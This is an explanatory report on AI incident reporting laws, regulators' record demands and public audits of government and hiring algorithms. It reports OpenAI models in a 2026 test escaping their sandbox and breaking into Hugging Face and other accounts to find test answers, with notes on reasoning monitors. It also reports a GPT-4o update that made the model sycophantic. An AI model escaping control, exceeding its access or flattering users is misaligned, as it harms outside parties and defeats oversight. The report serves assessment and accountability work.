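The share of wrongly flagged people who complain can also differ between groups. The benefits system wrongly flags 1,470 claims a year from people writing in a second language and 3,430 from everyone else. If 1% of the first group and 4% of the second complain, the office receives about 15 complaints from the first group and 137 from the second. Second-language claimants then make about 10% of the complaints. They also file 10% of the claims, so the system appears to treat both groups equally when judged by complaints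 alone, although it wrongly flags second-language claimants' claims almost four times as often.

The office can discover this because caseworkers check every flag and so can count every false alarm. It can't count everyone the chatbot misled, but it can make a rough estimate from two separate lists. Suppose 60 misled people complained to the office last year, a local charity recorded 40, and five people are on both lists. One in eight of the charity's cases therefore also reached the office. If the office hears from one in eight of all the people misled, its 60 complaints represent about 480 people. The true number is probably higher, because people who complain to one organisation are more likely than others to complain to a second. Calling a random sample of users would give a better estimate but would cost more.

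### Reports on AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, collects reports of problems with them in a public database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports on devices that use AI and measured how often four important fields were missing. They counted a field as missing if it was blank or marked "No information", and as complete if it was marked "Not applicable". This rule can undercount missing information, since someone in a hurry can enter "Not applicable" to get past a question.

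Some fields were filled in much more often than others. Babic and colleagues conclude that these gaps alone make it hard to study the devices' safety statistically, apart from the problem of unreported events. A report without a date or a place, for example, may be impossible to match with a hospital's own logs.

Complete reports wouldn't give a failure rate either, because the database doesn't record how many times hospitals used each device. An assessor should also check how many products the reports cover. If two devices accounted for 900 of 943 reports, the assessor would learn very little about the others from the total, which might only mean that two manufacturers report conscientiously.

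*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, another study of the same database, recorded only whether each device had ever been reported for each of 27 kinds of problem, using reports published up to August 2024. This avoids treating the number of reports as a rate, but a widely used device still has more chances to collect at least one report of each kind. The categories are also coarse. One covers all software problems, whether in ordinary programs or AI systems, so that category alone doesn't reveal whether the model was at fault.

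### What companies must report

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring it from developers of the largest models. The table compares these laws with Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and benefits.

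| | EU, Article 73 | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is reportable | A "serious incident" that leads to one of four kinds of harm | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition as California's |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | In force since January 2026 | Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 |

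Levi and colleagues give the American deadlines, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the two 2027 dates. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety authority.

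Under Article 73, the four kinds of harm are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect. In an example from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and a doctor then misses an illness. Latvia's central bank still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that gives the new start dates, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

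The draft would narrow the duty. A breach of fundamental rights would be reportable only if it interfered with them significantly and on a large scale, and the draft gives no figure for "large". The draft would also exclude harm from users' unexpected mistakes. Near misses do not have to be reported, because the Act requires actual harm. Under Article 73, makers of medical devices and many companies that already report incidents under other EU laws have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

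A three-week delay in paying one honest claimant would therefore probably fall outside Article 73, but the gap between second-language claimants and everyone else might be covered, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on language. The draft gives the similar example of a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. However, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A vendor that never breaks down its results by group may never become aware of this one, so its empty incident file shouldn't reassure an assessor.

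A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The provider must investigate, but must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder a later search for the cause. According to the draft, such alterations can include software updates, changed settings and overwritten logs. A provider that urgently needs to fix a dangerous fault should first save a complete copy of the system and its logs, then tell the authority and make the repair.

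Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the code of practice for these models mentions near misses three times, for example as grounds for reassessing a developer's safety framework, while the Act never mentions them. Signatories to the code also recognise that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, so they have one less reason to argue that an event falls below the reporting threshold.

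According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the three American laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Ordinary wrong answers, biased decisions and most near misses fall outside all four categories. A report needs little more than the date and a short summary.

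### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. One was a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, to look for answers to the test.

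Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these tests, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

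An internal team had also seen an early sign in late May, about seven weeks before the alert, when an agent got internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the agents' earlier activity was. After the security team made repairs, testing resumed and the models found new ways out.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers monitoring after release, and most of the monitoring evidence that assessors normally request comes from systems in public use. Neither would have covered this model. An assessor of a frontier developer should therefore also ask for monitoring records from training and internal tests, and for a list of unmonitored runs. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected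 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

It isn't clear that American law required OpenAI to report the incident. California's law was the only one of the three in force, and nobody was physically hurt, so Arnold and Llerena consider only the category on deception. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. The test was designed to elicit hacking, probably not deception. The hardest condition to meet is the higher risk of catastrophe, because the damage was limited. OpenAI did inform European regulators. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but future ones may not be.

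Arnold and Llerena object that the American definition requires a developer to settle questions that only an investigation can answer. They want developers to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields, and failures of safeguards, even when nobody has been hurt. The European Commission, however, argues in its draft that a low threshold would overload authorities with reports that need no action. This concern is serious for high-risk systems, which thousands of organisations may use, but much weaker for the few companies that build frontier models, especially if the first report is only a page long.

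A short deadline also has a drawback, because early reports are often incomplete. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July and named Hugging Face as the victim. A week later, it added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. A regulator with only the first report would have underestimated the incident. A brief notice within 72 hours, followed by a full report some weeks later, would give officials an early warning and the details.

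### Regulators' demands for records

Authorities can also demand records of incidents that no company had to report. On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

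The agency is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Its demands don't establish that either company broke the law. It also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could compare the marketing materials with a company's incident records to check whether it advertised a product as safe despite evidence that it wasn't. An assessor can make the same comparison on a smaller scale by reading the vendor's brochure alongside its incident log.

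*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices in response. The reports the Commission had already received probably didn't give it a reliable count, since it still had to ask for the number.

AI companies may face new duties. Curi reports that a federal task force that the FTC's chair helps lead announced in October that AI companies must immediately give notice of incidents and remedy them. A year after California passed its law, one of its remaining tasks is to get enough information about serious incidents to the government, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues.

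### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a brief account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and then a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

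The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. To train a model like this, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with a mix of "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

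The updated model did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release. Its scores on fixed sets of test questions, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked the update. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, explicitly discourages it.

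Some expert testers, who try out each new model by hand, said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though its test results were good. It released the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

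OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It spent two days monitoring use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Users had the faulty version for up to five days.

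OpenAI then changed its process so that behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality can block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testing by hand, and let volunteers try some versions early. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes contained too little detail. It said it would announce even subtle updates from then on and list their known limitations.

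The first account leaves out the testers' doubts. It attributes the fault to an emphasis on short-term feedback, which sounds like a purely technical mistake, but the second account shows that people were warned and decided to proceed. An assessor should therefore ask for the release decision and the testers' notes even when a company has already explained an incident publicly. Neither account includes how many conversations the fault affected or how much more sycophantic the model became.

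### Why an update reopens the testing questions

The updated model was still called GPT-4o, although the answer to question 1 had changed. Test results for GPT-4o from March were for a model that ChatGPT users no longer received. On question 2, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no pass mark for it.

The most instructive mistake falls under question 3. OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also used such ratings among the measures in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that measure whether or not its answers were good for them, so the test was poorly suited to detecting the fault that the new training signal was likely to cause. Developers should keep at least one important measure out of training to use as an independent check.

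The answers to questions 4 and 5 also changed. Sycophancy is most dangerous for people who ask a chatbot for deeply personal advice, and an average over all users can hide harm to them. OpenAI says this use hadn't been a primary focus. Its tests for misuse wouldn't have helped much, because the user was the potential victim. On question 6, OpenAI uses outside testers for frontier models and risky new products, but mentions none for this update.

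Repeating every test after every update would be expensive, and a direct comparison is sometimes enough. The benefits vendor could run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recent claims. If they agree on 9,700, caseworkers need to review only the other 300 to learn which version makes fewer mistakes, because both versions make the same mistakes on the 9,700. If the new version is right on 180 of the 300 and the old one on 120, the new version makes 60 fewer mistakes, far more than chance would explain.

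The vendor should still check whom the 120 new mistakes affect. If 70 of them are false flags on second-language claimants, the update improves the average but harms the group that the system already treats worst. The comparison also can't reveal faults that both versions share, so the vendor still needs to run a full test occasionally.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the vendor accepts any update that raises the rate of false flags by no more than 0.3 percentage points over the previous version. If the rate starts at 5%, four updates could each pass and together raise it to 6.2%, above the contract's limit of 6%. Each new version should therefore be checked against the fixed limit as well as the previous version.

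### Changes approved in advance

Regulators have a similar problem in deciding which updates need new approval. Manufacturers may leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork if every update needs approval, but if no update does, the approved version will soon no longer be the one in use.

A manufacturer that applies for FDA approval of an AI device can include a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make later, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

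Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment (the procedure for establishing that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then carry out a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count. A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

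The benefits vendor could plan to retrain its model every quarter on new claims, with the same pass mark and a fresh test set each time. The plan could also include moving the cut-off between 55 and 65. Using recordings of claimants' telephone calls as a new input would fall outside the plan and probably affect compliance. If a system had been assessed only for housing claims and the office began using it for disability claims, the office would change its intended purpose, even with no change to the software.

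Both approaches depend on somebody recognising which changes matter. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so a rule that applied only to substantial changes might not have covered it. To check the vendor's classifications, an assessor should pick several updates that the vendor classified as minor and compare the system's behaviour before and after each one.

### Proof that someone can stop the system

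Corrective action after a fault can mean repairing the system, restricting its use, returning to an earlier version or withdrawing it altogether. An assessor needs evidence that the organisation can do these things quickly enough to matter:

| Evidence | What to check |
|---|---|
| Change log | Every change to the model, cut-off, instructions and servers, with the time, the reason and who approved it; compare it with the versions in the monitoring records |
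| Repeat tests | Results dated before each update went live, on the version that went live, with a breakdown by group |
| Authority to stop | A named person and a deputy who can act at night, without the vendor's consent or a committee meeting |
| Time from alarm to action | Separate times for the first sign, the alarm, the decision, the stop and the repair of any harm |
| Rehearsal | A dated record of a practice withdrawal, including what went wrong |

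Emergency fixes also belong in the change log, because they are updates. OpenAI changed its model's instructions late on a Sunday night, which was probably sensible, but an assessor would still ask what testing the change got and whether anyone reviewed it the next day.

If the system runs on the vendor's servers, the benefits office may have no authority to stop anything. The contract should give the office notice of every change, the right to stay on a tested version for a fixed period, and access to the previous version for some months afterwards. Returning to an earlier version brings back its known faults, so the office also needs that version's list of limits.

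People are more willing to stop a system if they have worked out the effects beforehand. In an average week, the benefits system catches about 31 wrong claims and delays about 94 correct ones. If the office switched it off for a week and paid every claim on time, it would pay the wrong claims too, but it could recover some of the money later. A manager who knows these figures can decide in minutes, and might conclude that even a moderately serious fault justifies switching the system off.

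In other settings, the old way of working may no longer exist. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. A clinic that had cut its staff to match would suddenly have almost 80% more reading to do if it withdrew the system. Its emergency plan might be to go back to using two radiologists, even though the second had already left.

A rehearsal can reveal such problems before an emergency does. The office could tell only the people responsible for safety, then raise a practice alarm at 9:10 on an ordinary Tuesday. The manager on call might answer at 9:50 and decide at 11:30, and the vendor might switch the system off at 2 p.m. The office might then discover that the previous version can't read the new claim form. It might also find that switching off the system stops new flags but doesn't release payments already on hold, so people wait for their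 money until a caseworker releases each payment by hand.

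## How often audits find the evidence they ask for

Several public bodies have asked organisations that build or use AI questions like these and published the answers. Their auditors found records of a system's purpose and approval fairly often. They found pass marks, comparisons between groups and monitoring after release much less often, although British sellers of hiring tools did better than most.

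### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Dutch government had no common list of requirements for its algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the government, drew one up in consultation with government organisations and published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The Court then chose nine algorithms in current use and assessed them against the list. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

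Some of the nine did simple jobs, such as finding the right address for a traffic fine. Others helped to decide whether a business got COVID-19 support or whether someone was medically fit to drive. One, which is similar to the example of the invented benefits office, pays a rent allowance automatically if the application meets all the conditions and otherwise sends it to an official, which can delay the decision.

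The police used a system to forecast where and when incidents were likely, but didn't check it for bias (question 4). The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photos, and couldn't verify its judgments itself. If the algorithm wrongly rejected more photos of people with dark skin, the office might never have known. The migration directorate had also outsourced its algorithm, and neither organisation had agreed on responsibilities with its supplier.

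Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This weakens the answer to question 1, because an organisation that doesn't know who can alter a system can't be confident that the version it tested is still the one in use.

The Court chose the nine partly for their risk and effect on citizens, so its result doesn't mean a third of all Dutch government algorithms would pass. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. Two years later, the Dutch privacy regulator warned that government agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The warning covered the government as a whole, so the nine may have improved.

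### AI at the Australian tax office

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which reports to Parliament, went into much more detail in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). In May 2024, the tax office was using 43 AI models that it had built itself. The auditors examined the 14 models released since July 2023 and a group of models that assess claims for work-related expenses.

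| Evidence | What the auditors found for the 14 models |
|---|---|
| Versions (question 1) | Current and past code for all 14, but limited evidence that anyone reviewed every change |
| Intended use (question 2) | A clearly defined problem for 12 |
| Pass mark (question 2) | No technical benchmark for release for any |
| Tests (question 3) | A signed memo for 12 that the model had run successfully; no acceptance tests by users for any |
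| Groups (question 4) | No assessment of bias or fairness during development for any |
| Monitoring (question 7) | Technical performance measures for one; no tracking of effects such as extra revenue for any |
| Triggers for action (question 8) | Defined for one, in a document that nobody had approved |

The managers whose staff would use the models had approved all 14. But without a benchmark, nobody could say what result would have led the managers to reject a model. The signed memos don't replace a benchmark, because a model can run from start to finish and still give wrong answers.

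The auditors also compared records with each other. Staff had signed checklists stating that all 33 design documents for these models were "reviewed and accepted" before release. The auditors found evidence of approval for only 18, and the other 15 were still drafts. The tax office replied that staff may have recorded the final versions elsewhere, and acknowledged that it needed to manage its information better. The office's cloud provider also sent regular reports on its security controls, but nobody at the office reviewed them for two years.

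The auditors found that 74% of the 43 models had no completed data ethics assessment, the tax office's own check for problems such as unfair bias, but this prominent figure includes models that didn't need one. The office had required the assessment only since January 2022, and only for new or significantly changed models. By its own count, the rule covered 24 models, and 14 of them (58%) lacked the required assessment. The auditors thought the office was interpreting "significantly changed" too narrowly, so the number of breaches may be higher.

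More evidence supported the models for work-related expenses. In tests on data from 2015 to 2020, the new model for choosing cases was 19 percentage points better than the older method at picking taxpayers who had made incorrect claims. In July 2024, the office reported "strike rates" of 97.86% and 99.60% for two of the models. A strike rate is the share of closed cases in which staff changed at least one claim. The equivalent figure in the invented benefits office is about 25%.

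But a strike rate leaves out the incorrect claims that the model missed. The tax office estimated that incorrect claims of this kind accounted for A$3.6 billion of lost tax in 2021–22. It had measured a baseline before introducing the models in August 2021 but left it out of its regular reports, so readers couldn't tell how much the models had improved on the old method.

The office had also asked whether the risk model was biased, because men were overrepresented in audits of these claims. It concluded that men claim larger amounts and that the bias wasn't in the model. That may be right, but comparing men and women with claims of the same size would be a stronger test. A second analysis, on people who prepare their own tax returns, was inconclusive. The office completed an ethics assessment for these models in December 2024, more than three years after it began using them.

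The ANAO based its conclusions on documents and on what the tax office told it, so the missing fairness checks show only that the tax office couldn't demonstrate that the 14 models were fair, not that they were unfair. All 14 had been in use for less than a year, which partly excuses the missing evaluations, but not the missing benchmarks. The Auditor-General writes that the ANAO will keep focusing on governance while it develops the skills for more technical audits.

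In May 2024, while the auditors were gathering evidence, the tax office told staff to introduce peer review, regular performance monitoring and six-monthly reviews. It later agreed to all seven of the ANAO's recommendations (Australian Taxation Office, *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI*, 2025). It planned to have a common approach to monitoring all its models by December 2026.

### British hiring tools

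Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited companies that sell AI hiring tools and had agreed to take part. Some of the tools search databases for possible candidates, while others score CVs, games or interview answers. The auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed staff. The audits did not cover generative AI or tools that analyse biometric data, such as those that analyse emotions in a video interview.

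These companies had more evidence of testing than the Australian tax office. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), they had usually tested accuracy before launch, and most repeated the tests at least occasionally afterwards. Many also checked for bias, often using the four-fifths rule. This may be because their customers ask for results, or because a company with no tests to show is less likely to volunteer for an audit.

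One company hadn't formally tested its tool before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random". If one applicant in ten is suitable, a tool that picks suitable applicants 11% of the time meets that standard. The ICO accepted that this tool gave only rough grades in a few areas and that trained recruiters could change them. But it said that being better than random usually wouldn't be enough for a tool that makes decisions without human involvement.

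Several companies guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to check for bias. The ICO found that they generally couldn't show the guesses were accurate enough. Wrong guesses can make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If the company puts a random quarter of each group in the wrong category, it will measure rates of 27.5% and 22.5%. The measured ratio is then 0.82, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule when it should fail.

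The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part, but it's less clear what they did next. According to the audit report, the ICO followed up with certain companies where significant risks remained and confirmed that these had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations. The ICO's press release (2024) says that the recommended actions "were implemented", but in the same release one of the audited companies says it is still working on them. The report's more modest wording is therefore safer for an assessor to rely on.

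### New York City's hiring-audit law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

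The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products, but calls the audits "disparate impact" studies because they measure only one kind of bias against a few groups. An employer can therefore comply without anyone checking whether the tool disadvantages older or disabled people.

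Few companies published audit results after the law took effect on 5 July 2023. An early search found results from five companies (Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*). By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten companies.

A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion.

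Two employers could therefore buy the same CV-scoring software and have different duties. An employer that rejects everyone who scores below 60 needs an annual audit, while one that gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion does not. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and outsiders can't tell from its website how much weight its recruiters give the score.

The silence also makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate. Suppose a researcher checks 100 employers and finds five audits. The compliance rate is 50% if the law covers ten of those employers, but only about 6% if it covers 80. The city could make the figures much more informative by requiring every large employer to file a short signed statement of which hiring tools it uses and why the law does or doesn't cover each one. Investigators could then prove that a statement was false.

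In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". The department mostly waited for complaints, but when the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

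The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same companies, including doubts about the independence of the companies' auditors and the data they had used. The department hadn't used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

These were potential violations, and nobody has established how many were real. The department also took its 32 companies from earlier publications that listed employers with published audits, so neither review could show anything about employers that had published none, which are more likely to have committed serious breaches.

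The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for breaches without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations. Its reply is rather unconvincing, because a department that waits for complaints, and whose helpline lost three-quarters of the test calls, would have seen little evidence of non-compliance however common it was.

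Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises clients to list their hiring tools before the department asks.

### What surveys add

Audits show whether the records exist in a few chosen cases. Finding out how common a practice is requires asking many organisations and usually trusting their answers.

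The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI for its report *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 systems they were using or had used. For more than half of these, they said they hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks. Only 5%, or about 22 systems, were in the government's public register of algorithms.

The total includes 167 experiments as well as 120 systems in regular use, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). An organisation might reasonably do less paperwork for a small experiment, so the share without a risk assessment could be lower among systems that affect the public. But the Court concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, which makes their answers look better than they should.

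The ICO used a similar method for *Recruitment rewired*, its follow-up on employers, published on 31 March 2026. More than 30 employers volunteered to describe how they automate hiring, so the findings have no response rate and may not represent other employers. The report states that the work was "not an audit or investigation". Its main finding is that many of these employers probably make some decisions without meaningful human involvement and seem to lack some of the safeguards this requires.

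Many employers didn't recognise that they were using automated decision-making, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026). If a questionnaire had asked whether they used it, some would have answered "no" in good faith. New York's law has the same weakness, because an employer that misunderstands its own hiring process won't commission an audit.

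A survey answer can be far from the evidence. At the Australian tax office, someone answering a survey from the signed checklists would have reported that staff had approved all 33 design documents. The auditors asked for the documents and found evidence of approval for 55% of them.

Unflattering answers are more believable, since an organisation gains little by falsely admitting that it skipped a risk assessment. In the Dutch survey, organisations hadn't weighed the risks of more than half their systems. The Australian audit found a roughly similar gap, with at least 58% of the models that needed an ethics assessment lacking one. However, the two assessments cover different things, and the Australian figure comes from a single organisation.

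Public bodies that rely on self-reporting may not have a full list of their AI systems. In August 2026, the New York State Comptroller found that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how its own government uses AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). One criticism was that the city depends on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report lists a record number of tools (City & State, 2026), though that could mean either better reporting or just more tools.

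Outsiders without legal powers can do little to check such lists. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe for the code, training data and evaluations of models similar to one used by the city of Rotterdam. They needed nearly two years to get enough material for their analysis, and only Rotterdam handed over its model. Organisations willing to open their files may also keep better ones, so audits that depend on consent, such as the ICO's, probably make the field look better than it is.

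### Whether audits reduce harm

None of these audits measured whether people were better off afterwards. The ICO's 2024 report counts accepted recommendations, and the Australian report lists improvements to the tax office's procedures. The ICO's *Key findings* from its work with employers states that it covered organisations' processes and not outcomes, so it describes only potential harms.

Audits can change what organisations do, but the change may not help anyone. Some New York employers stopped using AI hiring tools because of the city's law, even when nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools. A recruiter who skims 300 CVs may be more biased than the software was, and no law requires anyone to publish the recruiter's impact ratios.

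The Netherlands Court of Audit describes a similar trade-off. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. The Court warns that without it, staff have more manual work and get fewer alerts about possible misuse.

To show that auditing reduces harm, researchers would have to compare audited organisations with similar unaudited ones. Suppose that 40 benefits offices use much the same system, and each wrongly flags about 5% of correct claims. An audit office could audit 20 of them, chosen at random, this year and the other 20 next year. If the first group's rate fell to 4% after 12 months and the second group's stayed at 5%, the audits would be the likely reason. The researchers would also have to check a random sample of unflagged claims, because an office can reduce false flags by raising the cut-off for flagging, which means it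 misses more incorrect claims.

Such a study need not cost much more than the audits. In 2023–24, 56 Australian public bodies told the ANAO they had adopted AI, and it chose the tax office first for its new series of audits. The ANAO can't audit the other 55 at once, so it could audit at least some of them in random order.
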